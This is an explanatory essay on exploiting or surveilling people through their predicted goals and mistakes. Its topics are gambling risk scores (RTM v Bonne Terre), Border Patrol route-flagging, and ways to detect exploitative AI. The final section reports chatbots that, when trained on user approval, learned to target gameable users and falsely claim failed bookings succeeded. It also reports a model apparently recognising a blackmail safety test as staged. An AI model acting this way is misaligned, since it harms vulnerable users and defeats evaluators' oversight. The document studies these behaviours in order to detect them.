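| Favourite time of day for gambling | Send an offer just before it | Notice when play moves into the night |
| Amount deposited and lost | Give big spenders more promotions | Check whether the customer can afford it |
| Response to earlier promotions | Send more of whatever worked | Stop sending them to someone who loses control afterwards |

As with the lottery buyer, a company can't tell from sales figures whether a customer who loses £300 a month is a well-paid enthusiast or is spending the rent. The marketing department doesn't need to know, but whoever is responsible for protecting customers does. A mistake here can do more harm than with a weekly lottery ticket, because the company can encourage an addiction.

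### RTM v Bonne Terre

A case in the English courts has revealed how one company used such data. The claimant, anonymised as RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), the trading name of Bonne Terre and Hestview. He sued SBG, arguing that between 2017 and 2019 it had unlawfully placed cookies on his devices, processed his personal data and sent him marketing, and that this had caused him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) gives his losses as £45,000.

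Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that, at any moment, SBG held about 500 behavioural data points on each person it tracked, and updated them continuously. It also received information from other companies, including 83 data points from one and 19,000 from another. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* adds that SBG's own data points included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether they were "high value". According to RTM's lawyer, SBG used these data to divide customers into groups for marketing campaigns and to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. The High Court judgment describes a feedback loop in which SBG used customers' responses to its marketing to monitor and adjust it.

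So SBG was certainly anticipating its customers' behaviour, but it is less clear whether it was modelling their errors. A propensity model of the kind described predicts behaviour without distinguishing bets that people want to make from bets they will regret.

SBG also had a system for identifying customers at risk and suppressing marketing to them. Computer Weekly reports that the company's models identified RTM as a high-value customer, but the risk system never rated him risky enough to stop the marketing. Its financial triggers were so high that he could not have reached them even by gambling all the money he could get. SBG's witnesses accepted that some of the marketing team's most attractive customers might also be those most at risk of harm.

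In January 2025 the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. He had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent to the cookies and marketing, but the judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, held that his consent was not good enough in law because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. She concluded that everything SBG had done with his data over the period was unlawful. She also accepted that RTM had been astonished to learn of an operation "to play his own behaviour back to him as targeted marketing". If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues argue, his astonishment is important evidence that SBG manipulated him.

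### The appeals

SBG appealed and won on all five of its grounds in April 2026. According to the official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the Court of Appeal's main conclusion was that the test of consent is objective. A company has to show that the person indicated agreement by a statement or clear action, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what the person was thinking. Consent doesn't depend on whether the particular person was vulnerable or less able than others to make an independent decision. IMGL's *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* notes that no appeal court had previously ruled on what consent means in UK data protection law.

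The court also held that the judge was not entitled to find that SBG used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing. It held that profiling him for marketing was not necessarily unlawful, set aside the ruling in RTM's favour and sent the case back to the High Court.

The best argument for an objective test is that a company can't know what its customers are thinking. Patrick Rennie, whose firm Wiggin represented SBG, told SBC News that the original judgment had put companies in an impossible position, close to liability without fault. A customer could tick a box, and the company would learn years later that the tick hadn't counted because of a condition it hadn't known about.

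This argument is weaker when the company has a model that estimates how likely each customer is to have that condition. But the Court of Appeal also rejected the idea that consent depends on whether the company knew, or should have known, that the customer was a problem gambler. SBG and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had both argued that such knowledge was relevant. So a company whose program gives a customer a 90% chance of being addicted is in the same position on consent as a company that never made an estimate.

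The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) suggests that some remarks in the appeal judgment, which were not part of the decision, may have made another legal argument possible. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that on 28 September 2026 the court gave RTM permission to appeal on part of his case. The issues he raised include whether consent has any subjective element.

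### How well risk scores protect players

RTM's case shows how a harm-detection system can fail, though a single case doesn't show how often such systems do. The system seems to have failed him because it used the wrong measure. A trigger set at a fixed sum detects large losses, but harm depends on how much a person can afford to lose. A trigger of £3,000 a month would miss someone who earns £1,800 a month and gambles all of it, but would flag a millionaire who loses £3,000 without noticing. The system would look quite accurate to anyone who checked it only against the largest losses.

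A better measure would still produce many false alarms, because most customers are not gambling harmfully. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, 2,000 of whom are gambling harmfully, and a risk score flags 70% of those and 5% of everyone else. It flags 1,400 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly, so only 22% of the people it flags are gambling harmfully. It also misses 600 people who are gambling harmfully.

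Whether a score like this is good enough depends on what the company does with it. Suppose that stopping promotions costs a contented customer £5 in bonuses and saves a customer in trouble £200. For the customers' sake, the company should then stop promotions for anyone with more than about a 2.4% chance of being in trouble, so a flag that is right 22% of the time is good enough. Blocking someone's account is a much more serious step, and 22% would probably not justify it.

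But the company loses money on every flagged customer it leaves alone, whether or not the flag is correct, because flagged customers tend to be heavy spenders. If it considered only that, it would set the trigger so high that hardly anybody reached it. SBG's financial triggers look that high from RTM's position, although this doesn't show that anyone chose them for that reason. In a separate investigation, which Computer Weekly also describes, the Information Commissioner found no evidence that SBG had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, but reprimanded the company in 2024 for using advertising cookies without consent during seven weeks of 2023.

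A company can easily harm vulnerable people without trying to find them. If past spending is the best predictor of future spending, a program designed only to find profitable customers will pick out many people with an addiction, even if nobody at the company knows it. A company's intentions are therefore a poor guide to what its system does. It would be more informative to count how many of the marketing model's highest-ranked customers are also flagged by the risk score. SBG's witnesses accepted that the two groups might overlap, and any company with both systems could measure the overlap.

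Even an accurate score protects customers only if the company responds to it in a way that helps them. A company could test whether stopping promotions helps by choosing customers with scores just below its trigger, stopping promotions to a random half of them, and comparing how much the two halves lose over the next few months. If the half without promotions lost much less, the trigger is too high. If both halves lost the same amount, stopping promotions did not protect them, and the company would have to try something stronger.

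### What the company has to know

RTM's claim was about data protection. Other gamblers and their families have sued for negligence, where a company's knowledge of its customers matters more. Clifford Chance's *UK Court of Appeal confirms no change to duties owed* (2025) describes Gibson v Betfair, the first of these cases to reach the Court of Appeal. The court confirmed that betting companies do not owe gamblers a general duty of care.

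The family of Luke Ashton, who had a gambling disorder and died by suicide in 2021, brought another claim against Betfair. When the trial began, Claims Journal's *UK’s Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers* (2026) reported their allegation that the company had encouraged him to bet, and that this had worsened his disorder and contributed to his death. Betfair denied this. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim and ruled that no duty of care had arisen, according to *High Court Dismisses Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (2026).

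Bethan Lloyd, a partner at Wiggin, thinks the ruling is important mainly because it narrows the circumstances in which a court can hold that a company knew about a customer's disorder (Evans, 2026, *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*). Wiggin has acted for the industry, including SBG, but her reading raises a difficulty for any company that uses a risk score. The score gives only a probability that a customer has a disorder, and a court has to decide whether a company that calculated 30% or 80% "knew".

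If only near certainty counts, a company can hold a lot of evidence that a customer is in trouble and still owe them nothing in negligence. If a moderate probability counts, a company that looks carefully for signs of harm takes on more liability than one that doesn't look, which may discourage companies from building systems that could protect people. One solution would be to judge a company by what it could have learned from its data, whether or not it ran the calculation. A company that had built a detailed model to predict a customer's next bet would then find it hard to argue that it could not have estimated the risk to that customer.

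## Surveillance: reading intent from unusual behaviour

Police forces and security teams try to predict what strangers will do. They mostly care about a few acts, such as a theft, an attack or a drug delivery, and they want to find the people planning these acts early, when the only evidence may be odd behaviour.

### From goals to suspicion

To turn goal inference into suspicion, an operator needs a list of feared goals, a prior probability for each, and an estimate of how bad it would be to miss one. The program calculates the posterior as before, and the operator should intervene if

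P × M > (1 − P) × F

where P is the probability that the person has a feared goal, M is the cost of missing them if they do, and F is the cost of stopping them if they don't. In other words, the operator should intervene when P is greater than F / (F + M). A guard who considers a missed theft 50 times as bad as a needless search should search anyone with more than about a 2% chance of being a thief. Even a guard who reasons perfectly may therefore search mostly innocent people.

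The helper and the seller in the maze used the same kind of rule, but the seller bore the consequences of their own mistakes. When a guard searches someone by mistake, most of the harm falls on the person searched. If the guard ignores that harm, F is close to zero and almost any suspicion justifies a search.

### Filling in the steps nobody saw

Early plan-recognition programs generally relied on a complete record of a person's actions, which is unrealistic when that person is hiding what they do. Geib and Goldman (2001) removed this requirement in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*. Their program has a library of plans, each divided into steps that must happen in a certain order. In their example, a hacker who wants to steal data has to scan the system for weaknesses, break in, gain full control of the machine, copy the data and delete the logs.

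The program can infer unobserved steps in two ways. If it detects a step that normally requires an earlier one, it infers that the earlier one also happened. It can also work backwards from effects. For example, missing logs are hard to hide, even if the act of deleting them may be easy to hide.

Suppose the program detects a break-in and then finds the logs missing. It must infer at least two hidden actions, a scan before the break-in and the deletion of the logs. If it allows up to one more, there are nine possible sequences. One has no further hidden action and fits either theft or vandalism. Two include gaining full control, which points to theft, and two include defacing a web page, which points to vandalism. The other four include a second scan, which suggests the hacker has two goals at once. Theft and vandalism come out equally likely.

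This reasoning is sensible when somebody has already broken in, but it is riskier when the person may be innocent, because the program treats gaps in the evidence as hidden steps in a plan. The library in the example contains only a hacker's goals, so if an administrator deleted the logs by accident, the program could not select an innocent explanation.

### What observers find suspicious

By 2007, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka had begun to consider how bad a goal would be for the observer. In 2026, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, used goal recognition to define suspicious behaviour. They treat suspicion as a state of the observer's mind that arises when the observer is unsure what somebody wants and one of the possibilities is dangerous.

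One of their definitions covers loitering, which is aimless movement near a feared goal. To decide what counts as near, they calculate the distance within which the feared goal is always the most probable one. Suppose a hospital robot starts 10 steps from a charging point and 10 steps from an MRI scanner that it must not touch, and the two are 6 steps apart. The distance is (6 + 10 − 10) / 2, or 3 steps. A robot that moves aimlessly about 3 steps from the scanner is loitering.

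Masters and colleagues showed 30 people short animations of robots in a hospital, robots in a warehouse, and trucks and planes carrying chemicals, and warned them about possible sabotage, theft or explosions. Participants marked 87% of the robots and vehicles that loitered as suspicious, and similar proportions of those that went straight to a feared goal or disguised their approach. They also marked 23% of those that took the best route to a harmless goal. That is a high rate of false alarms for ordinary behaviour, but four in five of the animations showed something dangerous, which may have made participants more suspicious of the rest.

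Every loiterer in the experiment was heading for a feared goal, so the results can't show how often people would suspect a harmless wanderer, such as a visitor who can't find the exit. That rate would probably be well above 23%.

Masters and colleagues point out that ordinary goal recognition can flag irrational behaviour but can't explain it. An error model could explain it, for example by inferring that a visitor is lost.

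### The Border Patrol's route algorithm

In November 2025, the Associated Press revealed that the US Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers to find those whose journeys looked suspicious. For *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) drew on interviews with eight former officials, thousands of pages of documents, and group chats between federal agents and Texas deputies.

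Roadside cameras, which the agency often disguises as traffic equipment, photograph number plates. The system links each plate to a location and builds what the agency calls a vehicle's "pattern of life". An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route, and staff can inspect the flags. The agency's grounds for suspicion include short trips to the border region, driving on back roads and using a rental car. It also tries to judge whether drivers are deliberately avoiding checkpoints. Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

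There is no public evidence that the programme uses an error model like the one in SIPS, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues listed surveillance among the abuses that concerned them in 2020. As far as outsiders know, the algorithm detects unusual journeys without inferring the reasons for them. Deciding that a driver avoided a checkpoint on purpose requires an inference about the driver's goals, and a missed exit could produce the same detour.

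When agents suspect a driver, they may ask local police to find a legal reason to stop the car. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the official reason hides the federal tip. In 2022, Texas deputies stopped Alek Schott at the Border Patrol's request. Court records show that agents knew he had driven from Houston to a town near the border, stayed overnight in a hotel, met a colleague in the morning and gone with her to a business meeting. The deputies held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

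In February 2025, a police officer stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was driving packages from immigrant communities in South Carolina to the Mexican border. The officer's stated reason was speeding, at 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, but the Border Patrol had requested the stop. A search found no contraband. The officer arrested Gutierrez Lugo on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers who usually paid that way. Prosecutors brought no charges, but his employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

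As far as the records show, both men did what they had set out to do and made no mistakes on their journeys, so an error model would not have helped them. The agents gave too low a prior to ordinary reasons for such a journey, like a business meeting or a delivery.

Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict policies, federal law and the constitution govern their use. It refuses to give operational details, citing national security. One former official compared the system to a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to develop in the field. This defence is reasonable up to a point, since human hunches also produce false alarms, but the cameras cover millions of drivers, far more than an agent could see.

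The secrecy also makes the algorithm hard to evaluate. If police record speeding as the reason for a stop that turned up nothing, nobody who reads the report will know to count the stop as a false alarm.

Four days after the investigation appeared, Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency and told it to stop using the system. Markey (2025) asked whether the agency had tested the algorithm's accuracy, how often flags led to stops or arrests, and how many flags later proved wrong. Two other Democrats, Representative Dan Goldman and Senator Mark Warner, also raised constitutional concerns, according to *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (Tau and Burke, 2025).

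Schott sued, and on 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable. His lawyers at the Institute for Justice announced the result in *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), but the verdict was narrower than that title suggests. According to Putman's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (2026), it centred on evidence that the traffic violation had not happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The verdict was against the county, so it doesn't settle whether the Border Patrol may flag people because of their routes.

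### One smuggler in 10,000 trips

False alarms outnumbered correct flags in the gambling example, and the problem gets worse as the behaviour becomes rarer. If 100 of a million trips were smuggling runs, and a system flagged 90% of these and 1% of the rest, it would flag 90 smuggling runs and 9,999 innocent trips. Only about 0.9% of the flagged trips would be smuggling runs.

If an error model recognises half of the false alarms as wrong turns or detours and clears those drivers, the share of smugglers among the flagged vehicles doubles to 1.8%.

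| System | Vehicles flagged | Smugglers among them | Share | Innocent drivers per smuggler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error model | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 111 |
| Error model clears half of the innocent drivers | about 5,090 | 90 | 1.8% | 56 |
| It also clears half of the smugglers | about 5,045 | 45 | 0.9% | 111 |

The error model saves about 5,000 people from being stopped, a large benefit. But police who stopped every flagged vehicle would still stop 56 innocent drivers for every smuggler, and might hold each of those drivers for an hour, as police did with Schott. By the rule for intervening, stopping every flagged vehicle makes sense only if missing a smuggler is at least 56 times as bad as a needless stop. Half of the flagged vehicles would belong to smugglers only if the system flagged just one innocent trip in about 11,000.

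In the last row, smugglers look just as lost as everybody else, so the error model clears the same proportion of both groups and the share falls back to 0.9%. Smugglers who know that the system excuses lost drivers have a good reason to imitate them. In the experiment by Masters and colleagues, agents that took deliberate detours went 30 steps on average before anybody marked them as suspicious, compared with 16 for those that went straight to a feared goal.

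An error model can also create suspicion. In the gem maze, the program gave a high probability to the red gem being the person's goal, even though the person never reached it. A surveillance program could similarly infer that somebody wanted to smuggle drugs and failed.

Suppose a driver heads towards a known smuggling spot but turns back five miles short of it, as happens on one innocent trip in 1,000. If a program assigns the same rate to smuggling trips, the journey isn't evidence either way, and the probability of smuggling stays at 0.01%. If it assigns a rate of one in ten, because smugglers get lost or lose their nerve, the probability rises to about 1%. The driver is then slightly more likely to be smuggling than the driver of the average flagged vehicle, despite having done nothing except turn back.

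Part of the problem is that the program models only the smugglers' mistakes. If innocent drivers take wrong turns that look like this on one trip in 100, the probability falls to about 0.1%. An operator who builds an error model to catch failed criminals therefore needs to model innocent people's mistakes just as carefully, but may have less incentive to do so.

The Border Patrol's real figures could be better or worse than those in the table. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme in California found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful searches based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's car, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Perhaps agents pass on only their best flags, or smuggling is much more common than one trip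 in 10,000 on the roads they watch. The accuracy tests that Markey requested would help settle this.

### Searching a month of somebody's travel

The base rate also matters when an officer already has a particular person in mind. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports a federal judge's finding that an Oklahoma sheriff's deputy began following a rental car only because it had California plates. Without a warrant, the deputy searched a database of plate readings from Flock, a private company, and obtained a month of the car's movements, with more than fifty sightings in several states.

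A search like this will often turn up something odd. If 1% of innocent trips look suspicious, someone who makes 50 trips in a month has about a 40% chance of making at least one suspicious-looking trip. An officer who began with a hunch can easily take that trip as confirmation and overlook the other 49. The calculation assumes the trips are independent, but someone whose normal route to work looks odd will look suspicious on every commute.

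In October 2026, the judge, Sara Hill, suppressed the evidence and called the technology "indiscriminate mass surveillance". The next month a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, found her reasoning unpersuasive and allowed similar evidence, holding that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes both rulings. A Californian court has also dismissed a challenge to San Jose's warrantless searches of plate data, according to *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026). These cases are about access to records of where people have been, and do not settle how much an officer may infer from those records.

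In September 2026, Cushing (2026) relayed a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity as well as their travel. The units pass tips to local police, who stop people they don't suspect of any specific crime.

More data could clear some people, since a hotel bill or business expense may explain a strange journey. It could also reveal more unusual behaviour to investigate. In Schott's case, the agents already knew about the hotel and the meeting, and requested the stop anyway.

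### Whose mistakes the model knows least well

False alarms are unlikely to affect everyone equally. Suppose that 5% of innocent drivers are new to an area and often get lost, and that they account for half of the roughly 10,000 false alarms in the example. If an error model trained mainly on local drivers recognises 75% of locals' mistakes but only 25% of newcomers', false alarms fall from 5,000 to 1,250 among locals, but only to 3,750 among newcomers.

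As before, the error model has cleared half of the innocent drivers overall. But newcomers make up 75% of the innocent drivers the system flags, up from 50%. An operator who looked only at the total would see a clear improvement.

Disabled people could face the same problem. Masters and colleagues count behaviour as directed only if it is continuous and never returns to an earlier position. By that definition, someone who has to rest every few minutes is behaving aimlessly, and so is a wheelchair user who meets a flight of stairs and goes back to look for a ramp. Either person would count as loitering if they did this near something a guard wanted to protect. This follows from the definition, but the experiment did not test it on disabled people.

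The experiment offers some evidence that unfamiliar behaviour looks suspicious. In early trials, participants often had trouble interpreting what they saw, so the researchers simplified the instructions and slowed the animations. Even so, the odds of participants marking a harmless agent as suspicious were 46 times higher in the chemical delivery task, the most complicated of the three, than in the hospital task. The exact figure is unreliable because each task had only about 30 animations of harmless agents, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

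Gutierrez Lugo's arrest may be a real example. His employer's customers normally paid in cash, but an officer who didn't know or believe that could take a bundle of banknotes as a sign of money laundering. Tau and Burke found that police had often arrested drivers on that suspicion merely for carrying a few thousand dollars. One case can't show how much more often this happens to immigrants than to other people. To find out, researchers would need to know how many innocent people in each group the police had stopped and how many had driven past unnoticed.

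Telling the program that a driver is disabled or new to the country may not help much, since personal details barely improved language models' predictions of individuals' choices. A long record of the driver's own behaviour would probably help more, as such records did in modelling individual chess players. A surveillance system might therefore learn that somebody often gets lost and is harmless, but only after tracking them for a long time. It would have the shortest records for people who have just arrived in an area.

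## How exploitative use can be detected

The gem-maze program gives the same probability that the person has forgotten the second door whether a helper or the key seller runs it, so an investigator can't tell from that probability which of them is using it. Watching what happens next may not help either, because the seller exploits the mistake by saying nothing, and a well-meaning assistant that failed to notice it would also say nothing. An investigator therefore has to find out what a system does when it predicts a mistake, and whether that depends on who profits.

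### Changing only who profits

A paired test detects exploitative use directly. The tester prepares two versions of a situation in which a user is about to make a mistake, changing only who profits from the mistake, and measures how often the system corrects the user in each.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to buy travel insurance, forgetting that their bank account already includes it. The assistant can read the user's email, which contains a letter from the bank about the cover. A tester writes 200 scenarios like this, with different users and mistakes, and runs each in two versions. The assistant's operator earns a commission on the sale in one version and nothing in the other. The tester gets these hypothetical results.

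| | Corrects the user despite the commission | Stays silent with the commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrects the user without a commission** | 130 | 50 |
| **Stays silent without a commission** | 10 | 10 |

The assistant corrects 90% of users when its operator earns nothing and 70% when its operator earns a commission. Each of the 200 scenarios has a version with the commission and a version without it, and in 140 of them the assistant behaves the same way in both. In 50 of the other 60, it stays silent only when there is a commission, and in the remaining 10, only when there isn't. If the commission made no difference, both counts should be about 30, and chance would rarely move them by more than 8.

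The correction rate leaves out a lot, so the tester should also record other outcomes.

| Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| When the correction comes | A warning is worth little after the refund period has ended |
| Whether the system encourages the mistake | An assistant that hurries the user into buying is doing something worse than staying silent |
| The user's loss and the operator's gain | One expensive silence can matter more than many trivial ones |
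| Whether the system can find the mistake when asked | An assistant can't warn people about something it hasn't noticed |

For the last measure, the tester can give a fresh copy of the assistant the same material and ask what the user has overlooked. If it finds the existing insurance 95% of the time in both versions, a failure to detect the insurance probably doesn't explain the 20-point gap. It still might, because a direct question may lead the assistant to find something it would otherwise have missed.

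### False accusations and false reassurance

A paired test can give a false positive if changing who profits also changes something else. An airline's assistant probably has better information about that airline's baggage fees than about a rival's, so it will correct some mistakes more often than others for reasons unrelated to money. Mentioning a commission might also make an assistant less likely to give financial advice. A third version of the test, in which an unrelated company earns the commission, would help to check this. If corrections fall just as much in that version, the operator's interest is not the cause.

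The operator may also have a legitimate reason for keeping its assistant silent. For example, an insurer might tell its assistant not to comment on other companies' policies because the insurer isn't allowed to give advice about them. The user still pays twice and the insurer still gains, but the test can't show that the insurer wrote the rule for that purpose. Chance can also lead to false accusations. If a regulator tests 40 honest assistants and accuses any with a gap that chance would produce only 5% of the time, it should expect to accuse two of them.

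The test can also miss exploitation by an assistant that never corrects anyone. Such an assistant shows no gap between correction rates, although its operator may profit from every mistake, so the tester has to report the rates as well as the gap. Exploitation may also happen outside the conversation, for instance in a separate program that decides which customers see an offer.

A system might also behave better because it recognises the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a language model's internal activity into text. The researchers used it to look for signs of test recognition in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one safety test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer who was about to replace it. It didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned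 a test, but the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the situation as a constructed scenario. Across a range of tests, these signs became less common when the researchers rewrote the material to be more realistic.

Paired tests are particularly easy to recognise if two nearly identical requests come from the same account. A tester can make them harder to recognise by using separate accounts, sending the two versions at different times and building the scenarios from real conversations. These steps would not help detect a system that behaves well with most people and exploits only a few, unless the tester's invented users resemble the people it exploits.

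### What an average hides

Suppose that 5% of a system's users are vulnerable, and that the system exploits them in 40% of their conversations and everyone else in 0.1%. The overall rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%. A system that exploited every user in 2.1% of conversations would have the same overall rate, but in the first system the vulnerable 5% suffer about 95% of the exploitation.

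A tester who poses only as ordinary users should expect to find one case of exploitation in 1,000 conversations, a rate of 0.1%, and has a 37% chance of finding none.

The obvious remedy is to report the rate for vulnerable users separately, but this requires knowing who they are. A gambling company may have a risk score that gives it some idea. Most operators don't, and people can be vulnerable in ways that no one has thought to record.

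An investigator with access to several conversations per user can look for repetition. Suppose each person has ten conversations, and exploitation in one doesn't affect the chance of exploitation in the next.

| | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of exploitation | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Users exploited in four or more of ten conversations | About 3,100 in 100,000 | About 4 in 100,000 |

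The two systems have the same average, but the uneven one repeatedly exploits hundreds of times as many people. An investigator can see this without a theory of who is vulnerable, and can then study the people who were repeatedly exploited to find out what they have in common. The method requires records that link each person's conversations, which outside testers rarely have.

### Models that learned to pick out susceptible users

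A system can become this uneven without anybody intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to get positive feedback from users. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. After every round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those users had liked and fewer like those they had disliked.

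In the therapy scenarios, users described a temptation such as drug use, violence or theft. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot's advice was almost entirely unproblematic at first, but when all users were gameable, it learned within a few rounds to encourage them. When only 2% were gameable, it learned to encourage those users while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else, which earned the most approval.

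Williams and colleagues made the gameable users fairly easy to recognise. They told the language model that wrote the users' backgrounds to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. But the chatbot also learned to target gameable users when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful after the same kind of training.

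To illustrate the targeting, Williams and colleagues compared one trained model's replies to two users who differed only in their character traits. This is also a paired test, but it changes the user instead of the person who profits. An auditor needs both kinds of test. Changing who earns a commission might have no effect on this chatbot, because it had learned during training to seek approval and nothing in the conversation mentioned the reward.

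Standard safety tests often missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Many scored no worse than the original model, and the scores of the therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users were indistinguishable from the original's. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved some models' scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

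Reading the conversations worked better, but only when the harm was obvious. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, could generally recognise a chatbot that was encouraging theft. It was less reliable when the chatbot tried to book a trip and its booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about the error. When the researchers used the judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of travelling. That is harder to detect, since an honest assistant might also ask whether a user really wants to visit New York in bad weather.

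The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. When Williams and colleagues let it reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An investigator who searched that reasoning for an admission of bad intent would rarely find one.

These experiments show that training on user approval can teach a chatbot to target vulnerable people, and that good average scores are weak evidence that it hasn't. They can't show how often commercial chatbots learn to do this, because no real people took part and the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems.

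### Benchmarks with simulated users

Researchers can run thousands of tests on simulated users without harming anyone. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) contains 1,000 scenarios about emotional support, consumer choices, life plans, social issues and decisions where the rules are unclear. Each simulated user had a personality, some psychological weaknesses and a dilemma. Yue and colleagues ran 13 language models through every scenario, producing 13,000 four-turn conversations. A judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies, such as false urgency, invented facts and emotional blackmail.

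Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average totals above 30 out of a possible 150. They were among the most capable of the 13 models, but GPT-5.4 was about as capable and scored significantly lower, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative. The models never flatly denied facts or doubled down on a false claim, which are two of the most confrontational strategies. They more often flattered users or obscured the issue.

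In a further experiment, Yue and colleagues kept the scenarios but changed the operator's instructions. They told the model either to prioritise a particular outcome, such as steering the user towards one option or making them more dependent, or to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 points with the goal-driven instructions and fell by 1.41 with the benign ones. Its score for emotional blackmail rose by 0.36 and fell by 1.03, respectively. For GPT-5.4, neither set of instructions made much difference to how well the simulated users resisted.

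This is close to a paired test, but the instructions specified what the model should do, whereas a paired test changes only who gains. The experiment also shows why a third version is useful. DeepSeek-V3.2 invented facts less often under both the goal-driven and the benign instructions, so adding an instruction can change a model's behaviour in ways largely unrelated to the instruction's goal. A tester who compared only the original and goal-driven versions might have concluded that a selfish operator makes the model more truthful.

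The benchmark's measure of harm is less convincing. Across 65 averages, simulated users resisted less when the model was more manipulative, with a correlation of −0.89. But GPT-4o both played every user and judged the conversations. When it rated a conversation as manipulative, it may have been more likely to rate the user as giving in. In tests with real people, Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative tactics did not reliably predict success.

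GPT-4o may also be a poor stand-in for a person about to make a mistake, since it was one of the models that expected people to be more rational than they are. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may lack real people's irrationality, changing emotions and ways of resisting. The designers also chose each simulated user's weaknesses, so the benchmark can detect exploitation of only those weaknesses.

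*Personas Are Not People* (2026) identifies another problem, which is that most simulated people have one fixed profile. In psychological research, behaviour related to a personality trait varies more within one person than between people. The same gambler may ignore a promotion at lunchtime and accept it at midnight after a large loss. An exploiter who can choose when to send the promotion will choose midnight, and a benchmark whose simulated users are equally vulnerable all day will not detect this. Simulations are therefore better for testing whether a system tries to exploit people than for measuring how often it would succeed.

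### Reading a model's picture of its user

A chatbot's replies may reveal little about what it has inferred about the user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research from the same year which found that leading models changed their behaviour based on who they inferred the user was, but rarely said so. Researchers have therefore tried to read these inferences from the models' internals.

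As a language model processes a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple program that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. To train a probe for education, for example, researchers collect activations from many conversations, label each conversation by the user's apparent education, and adjust the weights until the total separates the groups. They can then use the probe on new conversations.

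In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found evidence of a readable "user model" in the activations of several open chatbots. The same group had earlier built a dashboard for LLaMa2Chat-13B that used probes to show users how the chatbot represented their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could also change these representations, for example if the chatbot had wrongly classified them as children.

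Probes can look far more accurate than they are. Researchers often train them by adding a cue about the user, such as their level of education, before an unrelated request. Holmov and colleagues compared a probe of this kind with their own methods, which learn from ordinary conversations. They tested for 13 user attributes, including education, emotional state and trust in AI, in three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

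| Probe | Conversations with planted cues | Natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on planted cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Trained on natural conversations, all activations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Trained on natural conversations, compressed activations | 0.52–0.70 | 0.66–0.68 |

The probe trained on planted cues recognised them almost perfectly but did poorly on everything else. It had probably learned to detect the model activations that occur when someone states their education, which people don't do in most conversations.

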